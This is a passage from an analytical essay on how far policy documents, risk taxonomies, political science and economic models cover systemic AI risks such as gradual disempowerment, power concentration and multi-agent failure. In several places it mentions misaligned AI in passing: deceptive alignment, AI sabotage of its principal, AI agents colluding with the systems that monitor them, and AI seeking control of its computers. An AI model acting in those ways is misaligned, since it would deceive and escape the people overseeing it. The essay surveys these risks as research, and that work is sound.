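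The table has no row for gradual disempowerment. The hypothesis is spread over several rows, mainly power centralisation, devaluation of human effort, inequality and loss of human agency. Loss of human agency has the highest count of the four, but its definition is mostly about individuals who hand over key decisions to AI and end up feeling disempowered or losing mental skills. A rule that gives benefit claimants the right to a human reviewer would probably count as covering this risk, though it would have little to do with a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes.

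### Whether systemic risks fare worse than misalignment

Misalignment, or AI pursuing its own goals, appears in 38 federal documents, about as many as inequality (36) and fewer than loss of human agency. It appears much more often than power centralisation and multi-agent risk, but all of these are rare compared with security and reliability. These counts suggest that AI safety's concern with single models has not shaped federal policy, since misalignment should otherwise appear far more often than all the systemic risks. Federal officials seem mostly to write about problems they already know from other kinds of software.

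About 26% of the documents that mention misalignment cover it well. At that rate, five or six of the 21 documents on power centralisation would have good coverage, but only one does, and about four of the 16 on devaluation of human effort would, but none do. For multi-agent risk, the expected number is two or three and the actual number is one, a gap too small to mean anything.

Hung and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that questions about who gains and loses from AI involve many people and are hard to agree on. The second is that multi-agent risk is new and technical, and the law on who is accountable when an agent does harm is still unsettled. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that officials considered these risks and dismissed them.

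Franklin (2026) made a wider but rougher comparison in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Franklin picked 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, international declarations and AI companies' own safety policies, and scored each on 29 risks, using 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control, which are model-level risks, averaged 1.04, the highest of eight groups of risks, while economic and systemic risks averaged 0.30, the lowest.

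This is partly because of who wrote the documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's equivalent scored as high on alignment and control but 0.0 on economic and systemic risks. Companies that build models write about testing them, and as Franklin points out, no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. The EU AI Act, which no company wrote, scored 1.3 on alignment and control.

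Franklin's general explanation is that rules follow what institutions can already do. A laboratory already runs safety tests, so it can promise to run more. Cushioning mass job loss would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and nobody has set up a way for them to do so. This explains the overall pattern well, but one person chose the instruments and gave all the scores, so small differences between groups mean little. The high average for alignment also hides gaps. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in tests but has other aims, was among eleven risks with almost no coverage anywhere. Regulation designed to protect the financial system as a whole from AI was another of the eleven.

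### Dangerous racing or ordinary competition?

Competitive dynamics may be a smaller exception than it looks. It appears in 251 documents, more than a third of the total, but not all of them warn about dangerous races. If they did, structural risk would be among the best-covered subjects in federal AI policy.

The definition covers developers or states that rush to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. As written, it should exclude a bill declaring that America must stay ahead of China, because that bill is about the risk of losing the race, not the risk created by racing. But the two risks are described in mostly the same words, and Hung and colleagues give one total without separating them.

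There is reason to think that the total includes a lot of ordinary competition. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the classifier tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance-related language. An earlier version of the initiative's website, *AI Governance Map*, said that the high count for "governance failure" was unreliable because the model did not interpret that category well enough. The scoring instructions now include a specific warning about that category, but no similar one about competition.

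Of the 251 documents, 210 have only minimal coverage, and a document with just a passing phrase about American leadership would fall in this group. The other 41 are stronger evidence of coverage because they describe actual measures. But a language model might misclassify a detailed plan to help American companies win as a measure that addresses competitive dynamics, when the plan could make the danger worse.

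Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the same 24 risks. A language model did the first sort, and a person checked every classification. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. Yet earlier research, which Saeri and colleagues cite, found that the AI risks in US company filings were mainly legal and competitive. It seems that ordinary talk of competition doesn't count as competitive dynamics when people apply the definition carefully.

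The comparison isn't conclusive, since a company has less reason than a senator to admit that it might cut corners to beat a rival. Someone could settle the matter quickly by reading the 41 documents with good coverage. Until then, it is safest to treat 251 as the number of documents that discuss competition in AI, with an unknown share of them discussing dangerous racing.

The rest of the company results partly resemble the federal ones. Among the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, two misalignment, one multi-agent risks and none power centralisation. Thirty-two acknowledged no AI risk. Both companies that mentioned misalignment were among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, and 11 of those 13 mentioned discrimination. Some of the most important developers are missing because they are not publicly listed. On this evidence, big companies neglect systemic risks and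 misalignment about equally, and write mostly about conventional harms.

Devaluation of human creativity is the exception, since 25 of the 100 companies acknowledged it, compared with 2.3% of federal documents. The category includes AI that reproduces human art, music, writing and code. A software or media company could therefore be counted for mentioning a risk to its copyrights, even if it didn't consider what happens to people whose work is no longer needed.

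### What the archive leaves out

The reply to the critics is about research in economics, political science and governance, which AGORA does not collect. A bill can show what officials have taken up, but researchers might publish on a subject for decades before anyone in Congress drafts legislation about it. The federal counts are therefore better evidence of whether people use existing knowledge than of whether it exists. They are still relevant, because research that never reaches a regulator can't do much to prevent the harm it describes.

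AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about AI. Antitrust law restrains some concentrations of economic power whether or not the companies involved use AI, and financial regulators have long supervised markets in which programs trade with one another. The count of 21 documents on power centralisation therefore understates the relevant law, possibly by a lot. Hung and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading a low count as proof that a risk is unregulated. How much the undercount matters depends on the scale of the harm. A competition authority can break up a dominant company, but the law it enforces depends on a functioning state that is stronger than the company.

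All the documents in the federal study are American, as are most in the wider archive. Documents from other countries could change the findings for a risk with only nine mentions. For example, the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has an August 2026 report on risks and controls for multi-agent systems, which falls outside the federal study because of both its country and its date. Secret national security documents are also missing.

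Other features of the study inflate the counts. The 684 documents include proposals that never became law, so the counts measure attention more than protection. A narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. For the rarest risks, even a few classifier errors would matter a great deal. If the classifier wrongly found multi-agent risk in just 1% of documents, about seven of the nine mentions would be false. The actual error rate for this category is unknown. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has checked the classifier's reliability and corrects errors through spot checks, but a systematic validation is still under way. The classifier may also miss documents that describe the risk in unfamiliar words, which would make the counts too low.

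These errors would have to be very large to reverse the large differences in the table, such as that between security weaknesses, which appear in 332 documents, and multi-agent risks, which appear in nine. Smaller differences, such as 38 documents against 21, are less reliable.

### Thirteen categories of systemic risk

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched the academic literature in three databases for works that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "structural harm", "existential risk" or "societal impact". This produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts and kept 112, and a closer look reduced these to 86. From these works, Uuk and colleagues drew up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 "sources", or things that contribute to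 the risks.

The 13 categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Deciding how many of these are conventional harms takes judgement, because the categories describe kinds of harm and mostly don't specify how large the harm is.

- Five are clearly familiar in kind: discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights and information. People suffered large-scale discrimination and unstable financial systems long before AI, and societies have often recovered.
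- Three are about catastrophe, or come very close to it. Control covers AI that acts against human interests, warfare covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and irreversible change covers lasting damage to social structures and culture.
- The other five could go either way. "Power", for example, could mean a company with too much influence over one election or a small group that rules permanently.

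On this count, between five and ten of the 13 risk categories are conventional. Even these risks could become worse, and Uuk and colleagues include only large-scale versions of them. The description of the "economy" category mentions labour markets, inequality, financial instability and exploitation, but not people losing their say in what the economy is for, so its inclusion doesn't show that researchers have covered gradual disempowerment.

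The list of sources comes closer to what the critics have in mind. It includes AI replacing humans in one role after another, development races, failures that spread through connected networks, errors that happen too fast for people to correct, and too many users relying on the same model. These are parts of the mechanisms behind structural and multi-agent risk, but each gets about a sentence, and the list doesn't show how one leads to another. A production web, for instance, needs replacement, racing and interconnection to reinforce each other. Uuk and colleagues do note that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up like climate change, which is close to the critics' description.

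The review shows only that scholars have raised these risks. Uuk and colleagues recorded what the literature contained without judging its plausibility. They called the result a first version, based on a rapid review of the 86 works, many of them not peer-reviewed. The list is alphabetical, so a category's position does not indicate whether it rests on one speculative paragraph or a dozen careful studies.

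Using the review as evidence that other fields cover systemic risk is also somewhat circular. To choose their search terms, Uuk and colleagues consulted several papers on large-scale harm, including two from the AI safety community, Critch and Russell's taxonomy and a survey of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues. A search that uses that community's vocabulary will tend to find people who share its concerns and miss economists who study the same process under another name. So the 86 works probably understate what economics and political science offer and overstate how much of the work on these risks comes from outside AI safety.

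### The same phrase in Brussels and in finance

Uuk and colleagues took their definition of systemic risk from the EU AI Act. In finance, the phrase usually means that a whole financial system might collapse because its parts are connected, so that one bank's failure brings down others. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to satisfy several conditions, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
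2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from a model to the products and services that people build with it.

Only the last condition concerns connections, and the first limits the definition to general-purpose models. The 2010 flash crash is a standard example of a systemic event in finance, but it would not qualify because the trading programs were not general-purpose models. The loop between hiring and policing that Critch and Russell describe would not qualify either if the employers and police used a specialised algorithm. But a single powerful model that helped a terrorist develop a pathogen would easily qualify, although most people in AI safety would call that misuse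 of a single model and test the model for it.

The examples in Recital 110 of the Act's explanatory text follow the same pattern. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The recital also lists loss of control through failures of alignment, the problem that Critch and Russell said had taken up most of the attention. One example, an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, sector or community, does resemble the older meaning. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it doesn't include mass replacement of workers or the concentration of power in a few hands.

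This makes it easy to overestimate coverage. Suppose an AI company publishes a report on the systemic risks of its new model, describing tests of whether the model can help with weapons or hacking, or copy itself. The report may be excellent and do everything the definition seems to ask, but someone looking for work on systemic risk in the wider sense could count it by mistake. A search for "systemic risk" would also turn up papers by central bankers, who use the term to mean contagion between banks. A few of those papers would be more relevant to interacting AI agents than anything in the company's report.

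The Act's definition affects what people work on as well as what they call it. The Act required compliance guidance for the companies that build general-purpose models by May 2025, and Uuk and colleagues offered their taxonomy partly as groundwork for such guidance. Their taxonomy includes power and economic disruption, which go beyond the recital's examples. A developer can test its own model or let outsiders test it, but it has no obvious way to measure what will happen when thousands of other firms use the model to replace their staff. A developer that wants to comply will naturally start with what it can test.

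### What political scientists have published

A more direct test would be to count the articles on AI risk in the leading journals of economics and political science. Such a count might find few in political science. In *AI as Governance*, a 2025 article in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote that his colleagues "have had remarkably little to say about artificial intelligence". He suspected that the technical difficulty put them off, along with the debate about whether AI will match, overtake or replace human intelligence.

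This counts against the reply to the critics, because if someone inside the discipline thinks it has barely discussed AI, it is unlikely to have a large literature on AI's catastrophic effects. But that is one scholar's judgement, and he had some reason to present the gap as large because his article was meant to persuade colleagues to do more. He was also writing only about work on AI. Political scientists might still know a great deal about how rulers behave when they stop depending on their subjects.

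Farrell wants political scientists to compare AI with markets, bureaucracy and democracy, which he describes as systems that make complicated human relations manageable but lose some information in the process. They could study how AI changes those systems and whether it is becoming another one. Such research would bear directly on the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, even if it never mentioned extinction or permanent loss of control. If debates about superhuman machines do put political scientists off, presenting the subject as a catastrophe might slow the research.

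Scholars who study governance more broadly have written about AI for longer. *Governing AI*, the introduction to a 2022 journal special issue, places the subject within political and social science and proposes a research agenda across several disciplines. It describes the governance of AI as "not an issue of distant futures" because it is already well under way. This does not dismiss later dangers, but the agenda, which includes AI ethics and the limits of explainable AI, has more to do with present systems than with the long-run loss of human influence.

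Keyword searches would not give a reliable count of the relevant journal articles. A search for titles containing "artificial intelligence" would include a study of how chatbots affect exam results. Adding "systemic risk" would bring in papers on bank failures and on compliance with the EU AI Act. Neither search would find the older research on governments that depend on oil revenue. Counting work like that would require reading the articles and identifying the mechanism each one explains.

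## Economic models of advanced AI

Economics is the easiest discipline to examine this way because economists usually write their mechanisms as equations, so a reader can check which causes the equations include. Economists have published models in which AI does all human work and models in which it may kill everyone, so the discipline easily passes the topic test. The models do less well on the other two tests, mostly because of what each author takes for granted.

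### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Charles Jones is a growth economist at Stanford, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His simplest model needs three quantities:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person while society uses the AI.
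- d is the yearly chance that the AI kills everyone.
- v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c a year, measured in years of consumption.

Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption, so v today is about 6.

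Suppose society uses the AI for T years and then stops. Consumption will have grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive will be e^(−dT). Jones keeps the model simple by making all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, the best T is the one that maximises

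e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the answer. Using the AI a little longer puts everything at risk, at a cost of d × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to well-being, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). Society should stop when the cost equals the gain. Dividing both by d × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule

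v(c) = g/d, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than g/d years of consumption. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, so eventually they should stop.

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the long-run American growth rate, and d at 1%, so g/d is 10. Since v is 6 today, society should start using the AI and stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

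With risk aversion of 1, or "log utility", v(c) equals 6 + log c if today's consumption counts as 1. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's level. Consumption growing at 10% a year reaches that level in 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best policy carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

With risk aversion of 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1. v(c) reaches 10 when c is 11/7, an increase of only 57%. Society should stop after about 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. The large difference arises because well-being, which is 6 today, now can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate it.

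If d is 2%, g/d falls to 5. That is below today's v, so society should never start using AI, whatever its risk aversion. The recommendation changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. With log utility, a difference of one percentage point in d separates 40 years of AI from none. Jones describes his two values for d as "completely made up". Nobody could use the model to set policy, and he does not suggest doing so. But it shows that two people who agree about the danger from AI can disagree completely about what to do, because they disagree about how much being very rich is worth.

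### What extinction means in the model

In a richer version of the model, society gambles once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| Risk aversion and benefit of AI | Death rates unchanged | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
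| 2, with infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3, with growth of 10% a year | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| 3, with infinite consumption | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it a great deal. Longer lives are measured in the same units as lives lost, so the ceiling on well-being doesn't reduce their benefit. Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves them, because future generations would also live longer.

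This is clearly a model of the catastrophic case, but it contains almost nothing about how the catastrophe happens. It would represent a rogue system, a war between automated armies and the "production web" of self-sufficient firms by the same number for the risk. Jones leaves out spending on safety, which might lower that risk, and the option of waiting until it falls. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would reject this.

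Other economists have filled some of these gaps. Jones cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on protection, so society can affect its own risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* for an effective altruist audience, adding the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had settled on local optima rather than the best overall solutions. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal for some settings.

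The model also assumes a single decision-maker who weighs everybody's interests. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies the effects of very advanced AI, has pointed out that in practice a handful of executives make this choice. If the gamble succeeds, they collect much of the gain, and if it fails, everyone bears the loss. Even if those executives accepted the rest of the model, they would have reason to take more risk than is optimal in it.

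Jones's model also leaves out loss of power, a gap that matters more for gradual disempowerment. People in the model either die or get richer, so relative disempowerment, with everyone comfortable but powerless, would count as a success.

### Why labour's share of income tends to zero

A model of disempowerment would have to start with what happens to people's economic value. The best treatment of this comes from *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a conference volume commissioned by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of economists. The volume includes *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

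He assumes that for every kind of work there is some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", that can replace a person. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It covers physical work, with the computers controlling machinery, and even therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. The amount might be so large that nobody would bother. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. The argument then goes as follows:

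1. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless this work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include energy, logistics, science, decision-making and national security. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.
2. The number of people is fixed. If only people did some bottleneck job, growth would eventually stall there, so it pays to use compute for that job. In the end compute does at least part of the work in every bottleneck.
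3. From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. If replacing her takes five units, she earns the price of five units. People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise the computers would take over.
4. Pay therefore has a ceiling, but output does not.

When all work is a bottleneck, total output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100 and Q is also 100, workers get half. They get 10% when Q reaches 900 and 1% when it reaches 9,900, though their pay in goods is the same in all three cases.

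The theorem describes a limit and gives no date. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and, using a 2023 source, that all the world's computers together perform 10²¹. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take 13 years to match them, or 23 on the high estimate. This is only a rough guide, because a program might do a person's job with much less computation than a brain uses.

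Comparative advantage is the principle that even a country that is worse at producing everything can gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. Some economists hope it will protect workers, but Restrepo explains why it offers little protection from advanced AI. If people alone did part of the essential work, that part would stay the same size while the rest of the economy grew. People still have jobs in his model, but their wages don't rise along with the economy.

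### Would workers be poorer?

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and kept producing things in the old way, they would earn what they earned before. In an efficient market they could not gain by leaving, so their total wages outside the zone must be at least as high. Individual workers can still lose badly when computers become able to do the last task that required their skill.

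The proof works if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A farming community without AI would also need land, and would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then breaks down, but he thinks AGI would probably expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he says, wages plus the income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That may be true of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help a tenant farmer, who has to rent land. Human ownership is also less certain if AI systems or the companies they run can buy land. The argument therefore doesn't rule out absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford the basics.

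Korinek is less optimistic about wages. In one simulation he made with Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks are scarce and machines make them more valuable. Once machines do about 80% of tasks, wages collapse and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The 80% depends on the numbers they chose, but the pattern of rising wages followed by a collapse is worth taking seriously. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble would see good news for most of the transition. Korinek also expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which matters because producing food takes a lot of energy.

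### Who gives the machines their orders?

In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of compute. He suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource like land and share out the returns. Korinek and another economist, Lockwood, address the same problem through taxation. Because governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, the two propose moving first to taxes on consumption and later to taxes on the accumulation of AI itself.

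These proposals are sensible if a government is willing and able to carry them out. But Restrepo lists decision-making, national security and policing as bottlenecks, and his theorem implies that compute plays a growing part in all bottleneck work. Machines would therefore do much of the work any government relies on to tax unwilling owners, and the chapter has no variable for who controls the machines. It also assumes competitive markets, in which no owner of compute is large enough to set prices, although redistribution would be hardest in a world with very few owners.

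Restrepo comes close to the critics' point at the end of the chapter. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI nobody would miss us. Kulveit and colleagues conclude from the same premise that people would lose their power, while Restrepo discusses the effect on their sense of purpose. Korinek went further in a lecture, saying that the economy does not even need human customers and could run entirely for the benefit of machines. He admitted in the same lecture that he had little to say about the risks of AGI and alignment.

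Economists have explained the economic part of gradual disempowerment more precisely than the people who coined the term. Their models also account for its permanence, since a share of income that tends to zero never recovers. However, the models don't include how lost income leads to lost political influence, or how lost influence leads to further loss of income.

### Models of misaligned AI

In the models so far, AI either does what its owners want or kills everyone with a fixed probability. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes some newer work that models misalignment directly.

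Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who wants to use an AI for decisions but doesn't know whether it is aligned with her aims. They study how much information she should give it. For example, if a bank gives a lending program more data about its customers, an aligned program would choose better borrowers, but a misaligned one could use the same data to do more damage. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study when an AI adviser is useful even though it might be misaligned.

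Both papers address misalignment as a mechanism, whereas Jones's model uses a fixed hazard. But they consider only one person and one AI, and in Dworczak and Smolin's model the person can presumably still reject the advice. The papers essentially study model-level safety with tools from economics, so they are poor evidence that economists have dealt with the risks that model-level work leaves out.

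A 2023 model by Ely and Szentes is more relevant because it shows misaligned AI prevailing through an evolutionary process. If misalignment spreads this way, the danger comes from which systems survive and multiply, so one careful developer can't remove it. Competition between firms plays a similar role in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The guide lists only one other recent piece of economic research on AI under its heading for gradual disempowerment, a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre of how well American workers could adapt to losing their jobs to AI. That subject is much like the imaginary labour ministry's. The guide still lists what incentives drive firms, governments and individuals towards disempowerment as a question for new research. This is weak evidence of a gap because, according to the guide, its list of existing work is incomplete and AI wrote some of its questions. But it suggests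 that an economist starting on this topic would not find an established model.

### A theorem about unknown actions

Contract theory, a branch of economics, seems well suited to AI safety. It studies how a "principal", such as an employer, can get good results from an "agent" whose actions she can't observe. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a harder case, in which the principal also doesn't know everything the agent is able to do. Anyone who puts a very capable AI to work is in this position.

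The principal sees only the agent's output and pays according to it, and she can't pay less than zero. She knows some of the agent's possible actions and suspects there are others, but has no idea how likely they are. So she judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

Suppose the principal gives the agent a third of the output and keeps two-thirds. She knows of one action that would earn him 400 on average. He may know of an action that is better for him, but he won't choose one that earns him less. Her share is always twice his, so she is guaranteed an average of at least 800 without knowing which action he will choose.

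Carroll proved that no contract, however complicated, guarantees the principal more than the best contract of this simple "linear" kind. The principal knows for certain only the least that the agent will accept. Because he receives a fixed share of the output, his minimum implies a minimum for her. If the job she knows about produces y on average and costs the agent c in effort, her guarantee is highest when his share is √(c/y), and it equals (√y − √c)². With an output of 900 and a cost of 100, the best share is a third, which guarantees her (30 − 10)² = 400.

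In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute objects that this result assumes the agent can't severely harm the principal, for example through corporate sabotage. People who deploy advanced AI can't make that assumption. The objection is broadly right but needs a small correction, because Carroll sets the worst possible output at zero only for convenience. If the worst outcome is some fixed loss, the best contract is still linear, and pays the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds that loss.

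The possibility of a loss weakens the guarantee. If the agent doing the same job could also cause a loss of 1,600, Carroll's formula can be used by adding 1,600 to the output and subtracting it again at the end. The guarantee is then (√2,500 − √100)² − 1,600, which is zero. If the possible loss is a million and this job is the only action the principal knows about, the best contract guarantees only that she won't lose more than about 19,000. She would do better to leave the job undone. The contract is expensive because she pays the agent a share of every unit of damage that he doesn't do. If there is no limit to the possible loss, the theorem doesn't apply, because Carroll assumes that output has a minimum.

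Carroll himself adds that the model is unsuitable when the agent might gain a great deal from a harmful action, such as stealing all the output. That is close to the standard worry about a misaligned AI. If the AI seeks control of the computers it runs on, a share of the profits may not be much of an incentive.

The theorem still holds in the dangerous case, as long as the loss is finite, but it gives the principal no useful protection. Economic results probably often fail to cover catastrophic risk in this way, and the failure is easy to miss. Someone who checked only whether contract theory deals with agents who have unknown abilities would find that it does, with a proof published in a leading journal.

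In *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), UK AISI treats the difficulty as an open problem, asking what arrangement is best for the principal when reducing the probability of harm also makes the AI less useful. A company might, for instance, cut an AI off from the internet and accept that it will do its job less well. The Institute also asks how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and whether training an AI to care only about the near future would make it less likely to seek power. It presented this agenda as part of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million.

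Theorists have also improved on Carroll's result in other directions. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* lets the principal choose a contract at random and finds that each contract in the draw should still be linear. The benefit from randomizing can be arbitrarily large. But the paper still assumes that payments can't fall below zero and that the principal aims to guarantee a payoff, and it doesn't address the Institute's question.

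### Four assumptions that AI could break

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading. He accepts the mathematics but objects to how the models simplify the world. Economists have to reduce a complicated world to a few quantities, and he thinks their usual ways of doing so work only in an economy of humans. He questions four assumptions in particular.

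Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants, often just by explaining things or showing her something new, and she is likely to adopt their religion. If AI could change adults' preferences in this way, an economy that gave people what they wanted would not necessarily be serving them.

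Models also tend to assume that property rights are secure. In practice, he points out, owning something often means that a government or company records it in a database and that a state will use force on the owner's behalf. Many regimes have stopped protecting owners when it suited them.

Most market models require agents that can be counted. An AI system can copy itself, split or merge, so it is unclear whether a thousand copies count as one competitor or a thousand.

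Economists usually treat AI as capital, like a tractor. AI can be produced like a machine, but unlike a tractor, it can also learn new tasks and make many decisions, as a worker does. It might one day own property and spend money on goals of its own. Models in which only humans consume leave out that spending.

Kulveit also puts the complaint in numbers. Suppose an analysis depends on ten assumptions, any of which would change the result if it were wrong, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a good warning against treating a model as a forecast, but the argument is weaker than it seems because the assumptions may not be independent and many don't affect the conclusion that matters. The same calculation would also greatly weaken the argument for gradual disempowerment, which has many steps of its own.

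### How much of the critique survives

One reader agreed with Kulveit's general point but was disappointed that he gave so few examples of conclusions it would change. The reader doubted, for instance, that AI consumers or altered human preferences would change predictions of very fast growth or a shrinking labour share.

Restrepo's result that labour's share of income tends to zero seems right. It follows from a fixed number of people and a growing supply of compute. The share would still tend to zero if AI systems owned some of the compute and spent the income themselves. A change in people's tastes would not prevent this either, unless they came to value human work for its own sake and were rich enough to pay for a lot of it.

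Kulveit's critique is most damaging to the more reassuring results of these models. People can retreat to a zone without AGI only if they have secure ownership of land there and somebody protects them. A universal income needs a government that can collect from the owners of compute for the public's benefit. Jones's stopping rule has a similar weakness because it depends on v, the value that people place on their own lives. If AI persuaded people to care more about wealth and less about survival, v would fall and the rule would allow a longer gamble.

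Kulveit accepts that a narrow model is useful if the author marks its limits clearly, which Restrepo and Jones both do fairly well. He objects when people repeat a conclusion without those limits, and he thinks this usually happens in summaries and posts about a paper, which reach more people than the paper itself. His two main examples are Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which Korinek reads as predicting that AI will add 0.07% a year to growth, and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. These two differ enormously on how much AI will change, so his objection can't simply be that economists expect too little.

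Some economists relax the assumptions. Kulveit names Korinek as someone who avoids the usual mistakes, and Restrepo rejects the comforting version of comparative advantage that Kulveit also criticizes. Economists have also studied how parents shape their children's preferences. Kulveit cites work by Gary Becker on the family and by Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier on how culture passes between generations, but complains that economists rarely use such research in models of economies with AGI. This limits coverage, but someone who wanted to model AI's influence on human preferences could begin with existing equations.

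### Getting it published

It may be hard to build a career on such work. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* says that economists like to study trade-offs, but existential catastrophes are "corner solutions", where one consideration outweighs everything else. If the AI will kill everyone unless the principal shuts it down, she should shut it down, and there is no trade-off left to study. The guide says such research "might be difficult to publish", and that the questions may therefore be more neglected.

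An economist who works on growth and AI says that publishing on transformative AI is a nightmare because reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and editors play safe. He says a small change to an accepted model is much easier to publish but likely to be irrelevant. This is one person's account, and authors whose papers get rejected often think the journals are too conservative.

The subject is also somewhat embarrassing for economists. *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by Cunningham, adds AGI to a textbook model as extra labour, starting with the equivalent of 100 million workers and doubling the number every year. Labour earns two-thirds of income in the model. Cunningham says that doubling labour would raise output by a third, though the formula gives nearly 60%. Once investment catches up, output roughly doubles each year. This result follows from standard theory if one assumes that AGI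 exists. Yet Cunningham, himself an economist, expects his economist friends to ask why he is wasting time on ideas "so obviously wrong".

Jones's publication in a good journal shows that extinction alone doesn't put editors off. His article uses a standard utility function and the usual figures for the value of a life, and adds extinction as one more parameter. Restrepo and others have also written about AGI in the NBER volume, a respectable venue. If the complaints about reviewers are accurate, it would be harder to publish a paper that dropped the familiar set-up and included AI systems that own property, alter what people want and weaken the state that enforces contracts. Such a paper would also come closest to modelling gradual disempowerment.

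## Political science on AI races and concentrated power

Political scientists have long studied why rivals fail to hold back even when all of them would benefit, and why governments look after people they could ignore. Economic models of advanced AI mostly leave out both subjects. Researchers, some of them in politics departments, have now developed a fair amount of theory about AI races. There is far less work on how AI could free rulers from needing their citizens, although the idea draws on a well-known finding about oil.

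### Two teams and a dangerous prize

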